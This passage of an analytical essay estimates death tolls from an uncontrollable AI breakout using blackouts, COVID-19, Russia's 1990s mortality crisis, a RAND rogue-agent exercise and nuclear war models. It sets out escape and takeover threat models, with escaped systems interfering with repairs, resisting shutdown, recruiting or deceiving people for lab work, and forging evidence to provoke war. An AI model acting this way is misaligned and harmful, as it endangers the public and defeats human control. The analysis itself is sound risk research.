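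The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017) traced the 90% figure to a hearing in July 2008. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), supports this. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss, and reasoned that the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a mainly rural economy.

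That is very little to base a forecast on. The United States had about 30 million people in 1860 and 50 million in 1880, both before it had a power grid, so using 1880 instead of 1860 would raise the surviving share from 10% to 17%. Both figures count the people who lived there, not how many the land could have fed. The argument also does not account for repairs, foreign aid or emergency farming.

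The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* defends the commission, calling the idea that its warning came from fiction a "preposterous falsehood" and pointing to its long programme of testing electronics. But those tests show which machines would fail, and the dispute is about how many people would die as a result. The article also quotes Lowell Wood, another member, who gave the commission's estimate for more than a year without power as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Graham gave his own reason, so it would be unfair to say that he simply copied the novel.

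A death rate of 90% is about a thousand times Puerto Rico's. The rate for a year-long US blackout could be almost anywhere between the two, but a forecaster interested in one million deaths doesn't need to know where, because a million is only 0.3% of Americans. Applying Maria's daily death rate to the US population for a year gives 930,000 deaths, not counting starvation. A famine that killed one American in a hundred would add 3.4 million.

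### When the toll would pass one million

A blackout of less than a day would kill far fewer than a million people, however large the area. At Maria's death rate, a ten-hour blackout of the whole world would kill about 26,000 people. An outage of several weeks in one large country would probably also kill fewer than a million, as long as other countries could send food, fuel and equipment.

The danger rises sharply when an outage lasts for months and covers several large economies. The estimate of 530,000 deaths from a three-month outage in the EU and the United States assumes help on the scale that Puerto Rico received, but the countries best able to provide it would have lost power too. If food distribution also failed, the toll could easily double. At Maria's death rate, a worldwide outage would kill more than a million people in little more than two weeks, and probably sooner, because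 no unaffected country could send help.

A blackout might also be harder to contain and to end after an AI breakout than after a storm. Spain and Portugal restored power quickly, but nobody was interfering with the repairs, as an escaped system might. Governments might also keep the power off deliberately to stop the system from running, which Gruetzemacher describes as a last resort. If people died at the same rate as after Maria, such a shutdown would kill about 2,550 people a day in the United States, or about 62,000 a day if it were worldwide.

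## Biological weapons: COVID-19 as a measure of pandemic deaths

A pandemic can start very small and still kill a million people, because people who catch the disease pass it on. Infections keep multiplying even if the attacker stops or is arrested. A blackout kills people only while the power stays off, so an attacker who wants a higher toll has to keep more people without power for longer. Nuclear weapons could also kill a million people, but somebody has to launch them.

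The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads to two more, then four, then eight, and after 27 rounds 268 million people have caught the disease. Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2* that one round of COVID-19 took six to ten days, so 27 rounds would take five to nine months. If R is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and a thousand initial cases lead to 1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or 5,000, in total. R changes as people take precautions or become immune, but a modest difference in R can determine whether an outbreak dies out or infects much of the world, which gives pandemics a heavy tail.

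### How many people COVID-19 killed

Governments reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021. In May 2022, WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for the same period, almost three times the reported number. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) later refined this to 14.83 million, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. The newest figures, in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), are 22.1 million estimated excess deaths and 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023.

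Part of the gap comes from poor records. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that health services rarely list COVID-19 as a cause of death without a positive test, that countries define a COVID-19 death differently, and that politics seems to have kept some counts low. The rest comes from indirect deaths, such as those of patients whom overloaded hospitals could not treat. But excess deaths fall when a pandemic prevents other deaths, for example because people drive less.

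Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death records for only 100 countries, including six of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. They attributed 4.74 million deaths to India, almost a third of the world total, by extrapolating from 17 of its 36 states and territories. The baseline can matter even where records are good. Their standard method produced an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, but they judged the baseline too low. Using a simpler trend line reduced the estimate to 122,000. *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya* reports that global estimates for the two years range from 14.8 to 19.8 million.

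COVID-19 killed more than a million people however these disagreements are resolved. The reported count alone is more than five times that, and India, Russia and Indonesia each had over a million excess deaths. For a smaller pandemic, the choice of count could determine whether the toll reached a million. If governments missed deaths at the same rate as in 2020 and 2021, they would report only about 365,000 of a million deaths.

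### From infections to deaths

The toll of a pandemic, leaving out indirect deaths, is

deaths = population × infections per person × infection fatality rate

where the infection fatality rate is the share of infections that end in death. Barber and colleagues estimated all three terms for the period up to 14 November 2021:

7.74 billion × 0.491 × 0.00397 ≈ 15.1 million

About 43.9% of humanity had caught the virus at least once, but the middle number also includes reinfections, which bring the total to 49.1 infections per 100 people. The equation balances by construction because the fatality rate is deaths divided by infections.

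At a fatality rate of 0.4%, a million deaths require 250 million infections, equal to about 3% of the world's 8.2 billion people. At the peak in April 2021, nearly 17 million people caught COVID-19 each day, so that many infections took about 15 days.

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) found, however, that the fatality rate differed more than thirtyfold between countries, mostly because some populations are older than others. The median country's rate also fell by a third between April 2020 and January 2021, before vaccines could have had much effect, probably because treatment improved. The next table shows how much the rate matters.

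| Fatality rate | Where COVID-19 had this rate | Infections needed for a million deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057% | People aged 30 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| 0.4% | The world, up to November 2021 | 250 million | 3% |
| 1.0% | People aged 60 | 100 million | 1.2% |
| 2.1% | Portugal, July 2020 | 48 million | 0.6% |
| 20% | People aged 90 | 4.9 million | 0.06% |

A deliberately released disease could be milder or much deadlier than COVID-19. It would have to infect a large part of humanity to kill a million people only if its fatality rate were as low as those near the top of the table.

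### What distancing and vaccines change

Distancing and border closures reduce the number of infections. By November 2021 the virus had infected over 70% of people in each of 40 countries and under 20% in each of 39 others. The next table applies the infection rates of several places to the whole world, with the fatality rate held at 0.4%.

| Place | Infections per 100 people | Deaths if the whole world had this rate |
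|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.4 | 130,000 |
| Australia | 1.4 | 460,000 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 620,000 |
| Japan | 5.0 | 1.6 million |
| High-income countries | 22.1 | 7.2 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 79.3 | 26 million |

It was therefore possible to keep infections low enough to avoid a million deaths, but few countries did. Even Japan's rate, which was low by world standards, would have led to more than a million deaths if it had applied worldwide.

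Without control measures, COVID-19 could have killed many more people. *COVID-19 control in low-income settings and displaced populations* cites a 2020 model in which an uncontrolled epidemic caused 7.0 billion infections and 40 million deaths within a year. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* objects that the Imperial College team behind such models assumed too many infections, at over 90% of the population, and too high a fatality rate, at 1.03% in rich countries. The objection to the fatality rate has not held up well, since Barber and colleagues later estimated a rate of 1.0% in high-income countries. Nobody can test the infection assumption directly because governments intervened. Even at a fatality rate of 0.4%, 7.0 billion infections would mean 28 million deaths.

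Vaccines mainly lower the fatality rate. Giving everyone a vaccine that prevented 80% of deaths among infected people would raise the number of infections needed for a million deaths from 250 million to 1.25 billion. Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates, based on reported deaths, that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. The study's higher estimate was almost 20 million, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*. A later study estimated far fewer, between 1.4 and 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

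Even the lowest of these figures is above one million, but the vaccines came too late to keep total deaths below that number. The first vaccination outside a trial was on 8 December 2020, and Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.47 million excess deaths in that year alone. The daily infection figures suggest the world passed 250 million infections in about June. To keep deaths in a similar pandemic below a million, a vaccine would have to reach most vulnerable people within a few months, or distancing would have to hold infections down until it did.

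### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the institute's 2025 survey about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Most of the 46 specialists had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The first two columns below show the specialists' median answers for 2028. The last column assumes the yearly risk stays the same for ten years.

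| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The last row includes two kinds of safeguards. AI companies protect their models against users who try to bypass the built-in refusals, and the law requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove most of the added risk.

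The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%. Yet the median in the institute's later survey of 77 people was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The two groups were different, which may explain some of the gap. The first group may also have overestimated how much they could infer about real attacks from a test score.

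These forecasts use a threshold of 100,000 deaths. Reaching a million takes ten times as many infections, which is only a little over three more doublings if nothing slows the spread. But 100,000 deaths might also frighten governments into stopping it. A rough conversion is possible with the institute's 2022 tournament, in which, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biological risk experts gave a 3% chance to a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and superforecasters gave 0.8%. Those forecasts were for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. A steady yearly risk of 0.3% from 2028 adds up to about 20% by then. Drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales between 100,000 and 820 million deaths, as with the expert surveys, gives

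P(D ≥ 1,000,000) / P(D ≥ 100,000) = (3 / 19.7)^0.256 ≈ 0.62

or 0.44 with the superforecasters' figure. Roughly half of the epidemics that kill 100,000 people would therefore go on to kill a million. This combines answers from different people about slightly different events, so it could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an attacker working alone. If AI gave the necessary skills to another 10% of science graduates and helped them plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A few enormous epidemics could produce that average even if most killed well under a million people. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median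 estimates, but with a lot of uncertainty.

### What a laboratory trial changed

The survey of 77 people accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The median forecaster had expected 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

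After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among those who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. All these figures include accidental releases, so the chance of an attack is lower. The original answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

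The trial's percentages correspond to only about four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The models are also more than a year old. Respondents expected the AI group's success rate to rise to only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and to 11% in 2030. But forecasters in the earlier survey had badly underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test. If a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast probability of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

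### Whether an escaped system could act alone

In all these forecasts, AI supplies knowledge to a human attacker, who has the motive and the workplace and does the physical work. An uncontrollable breakout could make such attacks more likely if the escaped model helped anyone who asked, because its developer could no longer block dangerous requests. In the 2025 survey, safeguards reduced the estimated annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Losing them for ten years would add about an 8% chance of such an epidemic, and perhaps a 4% chance of one with a million deaths. These estimates are probably too high for the kind of model the specialists had in mind, because suppliers could still check orders after a breakout. An escaped system with its own aims might also have no reason to help terrorists.

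A system acting without human allies would need a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to do the work, because it runs on computers and a biological weapon is a physical object.

This obstacle is probably large. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that laboratory robots are not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need a human operator. Human helpers might not be enough either. In Active Site's trial, about 95% of the novices failed even though they had equipment, materials and AI advice. Much laboratory skill may be tacit, meaning that it is learned through practice and hard to get from instructions, though Parry and colleagues note that experts disagree about how much this matters. Buying supplies and recruiting helpers also give other people a chance to notice and raise the alarm.

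The trial may understate the risk because it tested novices, whereas a system with money might pay or deceive people who already have the skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, also describes biological work as increasingly automated, and NTI notes that AI models can write the code that controls some laboratory robots. If nobody can shut the system down, it can wait until robots are good enough to do the laboratory work.

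The strength of this obstacle depends partly on whether its parts are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped system has a 30% chance of obtaining each of three things: a laboratory, materials and skilled labour. If the three are independent, its chance of obtaining them all is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If enough money would buy all three, and 30% is its chance of getting that money, its chance of obtaining them all is 30%. Today's evidence, from robots that still need operators and novices who mostly fail, supports a low figure for the first months after a breakout but is a much weaker guide to the tenth year.

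## Economic collapse: Russia in the 1990s

An escaped AI system could damage an economy without a laboratory, because payments, payrolls and orders for goods already run on computers. But economic collapse kills slowly, and the deaths look like ordinary heart attacks, accidents and suicides. The clearest modern example is Russia around the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. Income per person fell by about 9% a year between 1990 and 1995, nearly 40% in all, although official figures may overstate the fall.

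Male life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and female life expectancy fell by 3.3 years, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). *Demographic implications of the Russian mortality crisis* (Bennett and colleagues, 1998) calls this the steepest national decline ever recorded without war, oppression, famine or major disease.

### How many people died

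The most widely cited estimate comes from *Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003), which covers deaths between the ages of 15 and 69 from 1992 to 2001. If death rates had stayed at their 1991 level, about 2.14 million fewer men and 625,000 fewer women would have died, a total of 2.77 million. The paper reports this total as a range of 2.5 to 3 million.

Death rates in Russia might also have improved. If they had fallen by about 3% a year, as they did in the Czech Republic, another 1.27 million people would have survived. Using this baseline raises the excess to about 4 million deaths.

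Bennett and colleagues estimate at least 1.36 million excess deaths between 1990 and 1995. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites 4 million for the same years, which looks too high. Russia registered 11.8 million deaths in those years, only 2.3 million more than if annual deaths had stayed at the 1989 level. For the excess to reach 4 million, the normal number of deaths would have to be 18% below the 1989 level. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* puts the excess at ten million for all the former communist countries of Europe between 1990 and 2000.

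### The dispute over causes

Infant mortality fell in Russia, although economic crises often kill infants and the elderly first. Between 1989 and 1994 the death rate rose by 74% among men aged 35 to 44 and by only 14% among men aged 75 to 84. Heart and circulatory diseases accounted for 42% of the rise in male mortality, and external causes, such as alcohol poisoning, murder and suicide, for another 33%. Some of the largest falls in life expectancy were in Russia's wealthiest regions.

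Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations by comparing 23 former communist countries and by using a survey that followed about 11,000 Russians.

| Suspected cause | Share of the rise in deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | About a quarter | Drinking rose by 25–30% between 1992 and 1994 as alcohol became relatively cheaper |
| Stress | About a quarter | Deaths rose more where the minimum wage fell further behind average pay |
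| Medical care | Little | Stroke patients in one Siberian city were as likely to survive as before |
| Smoking, obesity and similar risks | Little | These hardly changed |
| Diet | About 3% | People ate slightly less fruit and vegetables |
| Poverty and hunger | Little | Neither poverty nor selling possessions to buy food predicted death |
| Unexplained | About half | – |

Other researchers give alcohol a larger role. David Zaridze, who led a study of almost 49,000 deaths in three Siberian towns, estimated that increased drinking since 1987 had killed 3 million Russians (The Moscow Times, *Alcohol blamed for half of premature deaths in 90s*). IZA World of Labor gives more weight to medical care than Brainerd and Cutler do, because health spending fell and more hospital patients died. But it finds that worse care can't explain why deaths rose fastest among men, or why most of the rise came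 from causes that medical treatment does little to prevent.

The fiercest argument was over whether rapid privatisation raised death rates. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared countries that sold off state companies at different speeds. According to *Privatisation raised death rate*, a news report carried by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG, they linked mass privatisation to a 12.8% increase in deaths and to as many as a million deaths among working-age men. *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?* re-examined the same data and disputed the link.

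Azarova and colleagues later used a different method. They matched ten Russian towns where the main employer was privatized quickly with ten where this happened slowly, and asked residents about relatives who had lived through the 1990s. Working-age men had a 13% higher death rate in the fast towns than in the slow ones (95% interval 1% to 26%). The employers had often provided housing and health care as well as jobs, and local governments could not afford to replace these services. The result supports a link between rapid privatization and higher mortality, but the interval only just excludes zero.

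A more fundamental challenge is that many of the victims might have died earlier if the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had not restricted alcohol from 1985 to 1988. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, found that the regions that drank most before the campaign had the largest falls in deaths during it and the largest rises afterwards. They estimate that the campaign prevented about 1.6 million deaths and that its end led to about 2.15 million between 1992 and 1995. Allowing for local income, employment and privatisation made little difference to the results. On this view, deaths were unusually low in the late 1980s, which makes those years a misleading baseline.

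However, the estimate of 2.15 million is slightly more than the whole increase in deaths over 1989 levels in those four years, which was 2.11 million. Taken literally, it would mean that the economic collapse caused none of the increase, though Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge wide confidence intervals. The campaign also raised life expectancy by only about three years, less than half of what men then lost. Its end can't easily explain why the death rate among middle-aged men rose by 21% in three years after Russia's next financial crisis, in 1998.

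Brainerd and Cutler's shares allow a rough estimate of the deaths caused by the collapse. The quarter attributed to stress is about 690,000 of the 2.77 million extra deaths. Adding the quarter attributed to alcohol gives 1.4 million, but the alcohol deaths should be included only if the collapse caused the extra drinking, for example through job losses. Including the unexplained half brings the total back to 2.77 million. The collapse probably killed more than a million people, though this is less certain than the fact that more than a million extra people died.

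### Why the Great Depression was different

Mortality in the United States fell during the Great Depression, unlike in Russia in the 1990s. US output shrank by as much as 14% and unemployment reached 23%, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that mortality fell at almost all ages between 1930 and 1933. Suicides increased but made up less than 2% of deaths. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, according to phys.org's *Study: Life and death during the Great Depression* (2009).

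This doesn't mean that the Depression saved lives. *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression* (Bruckner, Ima and colleagues, 2018) projected life expectancy from the 1900–1929 trend. The actual rise was within the projected range, except among nonwhite Americans, whose life expectancy rose faster. *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2011) reports a study of 114 cities. More bank closures were associated with more suicides and fewer road deaths, but had no significant effect on other causes of death.

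The city study suggests that two policies helped prevent a mortality crisis in the United States: the New Deal, a programme of public works and social insurance, and Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. The New Deal began only in 1933, so it can't explain why no crisis occurred in the first three years of the slump. Prohibition was in force from the start, and alcohol-related deaths rose after the ban ended in 1933. In Russia, by contrast, alcohol was becoming cheaper as the slump began.

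Central Europe also avoided most of Russia's losses, as the next table shows. The last column applies each country's death rate to a larger or smaller population, as with Hurricane Maria.

| Country and period | Excess deaths | People needed for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1992–2001, compared with Czech-style improvement | 4.03 million | 37 million |
| Russia, 1992–2001, compared with 1991 death rates | 2.77 million | 54 million |
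| Russia, 1990–1995, lowest estimate | 1.36 million | 110 million |
| Hungary, 1990–1993 | 13,700 | 760 million |
| Poland, 1990–1991, men only | 8,400 | 4.5 billion |
| United States, 1930–1933 | No overall rise | – |

IZA World of Labor attributes central Europe's quick recovery partly to shorter recessions and partly to unemployment pay, job programmes and higher public spending on health. In Poland the minimum wage was 34% of average pay in 2001, while in Russia it had fallen below 6%.

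The size of an economic loss is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths. Across the former communist countries, the correlation between growth in output and the change in male mortality was −0.60 from 1989 to 1994, so output accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in how male mortality changed (0.60² = 0.36). From 1994 to 2000 the correlation was −0.13, and output accounted for less than 2%. In Apollo Research's scenario, the shutdown of an automated economy reduces output about as much as the Great Depression did. Such a shutdown could kill millions of people or almost none.

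### What carries over to an AI breakout

The closest Russian parallel to an attack on payments is a crisis in which the state left many pensioners unpaid for a long time. Jensen and Richter (2004), in *The health implications of social security failure*, found that poverty doubled among these pensioners, who also ate less, used less medicine and were 5% more likely to die in the following two years.

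If a breakout raised the death rate by the same 5% for two years, a million excess deaths would require a population that normally has

1,000,000 / (0.05 × 2) = 10 million deaths a year

This is about a sixth of the world total, or roughly 1.4 billion people. The figure is rough because it applies an effect measured among pensioners to everyone. The pensioners' households also replaced a fifth of the lost income by working more and selling possessions. If the payment system failed, buyers and employers might have no way to pay households, and the death rate could rise much further.

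A breakout could reproduce several features of the Russian collapse. People could lose their jobs, benefits and job-based health care at the same time, and a government that could not collect taxes or pay staff would struggle to replace them. The damage could also last for years if an escaped system kept interfering with repairs. But a bank outage that engineers fix within a week would have little in common with Russia in the 1990s.

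Other features were particular to Russia. Binge drinking was common, the state had just relaxed its limits on alcohol, and male death rates in 1991 were already about 20% higher than in the Czech Republic. A similar collapse in a healthier country that drank less would probably kill a smaller share of its people.

The Russian death rate is not an upper limit for a breakout, however, because Russia's food supply and basic medical care kept working. The share of Russians who were underweight did not change, and deaths in childbirth rose only from 49 to 53 per 100,000 births between 1989 and 1995. A breakout that stopped trade or cut supply chains could cause shortages of food, insulin or antibiotics, which would kill people much faster than stress or alcohol. As with a blackout, a worldwide failure would leave no unaffected country to send supplies.

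### A million deaths, but never in one year

Russia registered 1.69 million deaths in 1991. The next table shows how far each later year exceeded that number.

| Year | Registered deaths | Deaths above the 1991 number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.81 million | 117,000 | 117,000 |
| 1993 | 2.13 million | 439,000 | 555,000 |
| 1994 | 2.30 million | 611,000 | 1.17 million |
| 1995 | 2.20 million | 513,000 | 1.68 million |
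| 1996 | 2.08 million | 392,000 | 2.07 million |
| 1997 | 2.02 million | 325,000 | 2.40 million |
| 1998 | 1.99 million | 298,000 | 2.69 million |
| 1999 | 2.14 million | 454,000 | 3.15 million |
| 2000 | 2.23 million | 535,000 | 3.68 million |
| 2001 | 2.25 million | 564,000 | 4.25 million |

Excess deaths total over four million across the ten years, with 611,000 in the worst year. These figures are too high because an ageing population would have more deaths each year anyway. Scaling them down to match Men and colleagues' total of 2.77 million, which excludes people over 69, gives about 400,000 excess deaths in the worst year and a running total that passes one million in 1995.

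Whether at least a million people died therefore depends on the period over which deaths are counted. A forecaster who stopped counting at the end of 1992 would have recorded 117,000 deaths at most. The Russian crisis would never have met the threshold in Samotsvety's question, which requires a million deaths in a single year, but it could have met the one in Manifold's series, which sets no time limit.

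A longer window would not settle what caused the deaths. A doctor who certifies a death from a heart attack or suicide has no reason to mention the economy, and researchers still disagreed about the causes in 2017, more than two decades after the worst year. After a breakout, researchers would also have to separate the AI system's effects from the effects of the government's response and any recession already under way.

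Even ten years would have been too short to cover the whole Russian crisis. Registered deaths kept rising until 2003, and male life expectancy did not return to its 1989 level until 2013.

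## Conflict and the human response: RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents

Russia's economic collapse took about four years to cause a million excess deaths. A war can kill that many people in a day, and leaders might start one because they blamed a rival country for an AI system's attack. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how US officials and policy analysts would respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025.

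Each run lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 players acting as the president's senior security advisers. The scenario opened with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies reported similar attacks worldwide. After the players discussed what the president should do, the scenario jumped ahead a week. They then learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

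Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. The scenario is therefore close to an uncontrollable breakout, and its direct death toll is 26.

### Whom the players blamed

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Attitude to China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
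| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| An uncontrolled AI system | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close co-operation against a rogue AI system. Yet in the first half of the exercise, they had to advise the president without knowing which response was right.

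Players said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also worried that China or another country would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. China might, however, mistake American measures to deter an attack for preparations to launch one.

Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised. In all four runs, players also wanted a private channel to China, set up by the two governments before any crisis.

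The exercise shows that misidentifying the attacker could be dangerous, but it can't show how likely that is. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the last run. The designers told everyone the true cause after a week, and no run went on to simulate a war. Players also risk nothing by recommending a tough response in a two-hour game.

A real investigation could take longer than a week. In July 2026, OpenAI began investigating its own agents only after a security alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off, even though those agents were not trying to pass as Chinese hackers. Discussion of such incidents in Washington also already includes suspicion of China. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the break-in by an American company's agents and a speech on AI by Xi Jinping as two signs of a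 new age of cyber strategy. In response, CSIS held its own exercise on 21 July with members of two congressional committees, one of which deals only with competition with China.

### From 26 deaths to a million

For a mistake of this kind to raise the toll from 26 to a million, leaders would have to blame the wrong country, attack it, and fail to stop the fighting before it becomes a major war. The war would then have to kill at least a million people.

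Suppose the chance of the first step is 40%, the chance of the second is 20% if the first happens, and the chance of the third is 30% if the second does. These numbers are invented. For the last step, one of Samotsvety's forecasters gave a rough figure of 40% for the chance that a conflict over Taiwan would kill more than a million people in a year. The chance of the whole sequence is then

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

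Leaders have several opportunities to avoid the war, which keeps its estimated chance low. But an escaped system trying to start a war, or only to distract its opponents, could interfere with each opportunity. It could forge evidence against another country or corrupt the messages that leaders use to calm a crisis. In one run of the exercise, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If interference doubled the chance of each of the first three steps, the overall chance would rise eightfold, to about 8%.

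Leaders could also go to war after correctly identifying an AI system as the attacker, if they suspected a rival of releasing it on purpose. Players wanted a way to tell an accident from an attack. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping a system that has spread across the world requires either international co-ordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. A government that bombed a data centre in another country to destroy an escaped system might also end up at war with that country.

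### How many people a nuclear war would kill

If such a war became nuclear, a million deaths would be a low estimate. In 2022, researchers combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and counted deaths from the explosions separately from deaths by starvation afterwards. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and reduce harvests around the world.

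| War | Weapons | Deaths from the explosions | People who would starve within about two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small weapons | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

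The small weapons have a yield of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and the others have a yield of 100.

The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that each gives some of its people just enough to survive and the rest nothing. In the smallest war, the world's main crops would provide only about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the same models, everyone would have enough if countries shared food evenly, so the 255 million deaths would result from how people distributed it. Even after the 500-weapon war there could be enough, but only if people ate all the crops they now feed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared everything equally across the world. After the largest war, crop production would fall by about 90%, and there would be too little food for everyone however people shared it.

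Killing a million people would take far fewer weapons than any of these wars uses. In the smallest war, each weapon kills an average of 270,000 people outright, so four would be enough. In the largest, the average is about 82,000, so it would take 13. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. At these averages, the single warhead would kill fewer than a million people outright, and each of the other scenarios would kill at least a million if 13 or more of its warheads hit cities.

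The review also criticises earlier research for assuming that countries would fire all their weapons, when they would more likely fire about half. If half as many weapons were used in the largest war, the explosions would still kill well over 100 million people.

### The dispute over the climate models

Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would cool the planet enough to cause worldwide famine. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups. One, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two American universities, concluded that such a war would cause a global nuclear winter. The other, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found smaller effects on the climate and no nuclear winter. The groups made different assumptions about the fires and how much soot these would produce.

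The Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty 15-kiloton weapons, as in the first row of the table. Its critics, led by the climate scientist Alan Robock, objected that the simulated cities contained too little to burn, the wind was too strong, the simulation was too short, and it left out the heat released when clouds form, which could carry smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the first objection with new simulations that used a range of fuel loads. They also said their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was below the threshold for a firestorm, but agreed that the effect of heat from cloud formation needed more work.

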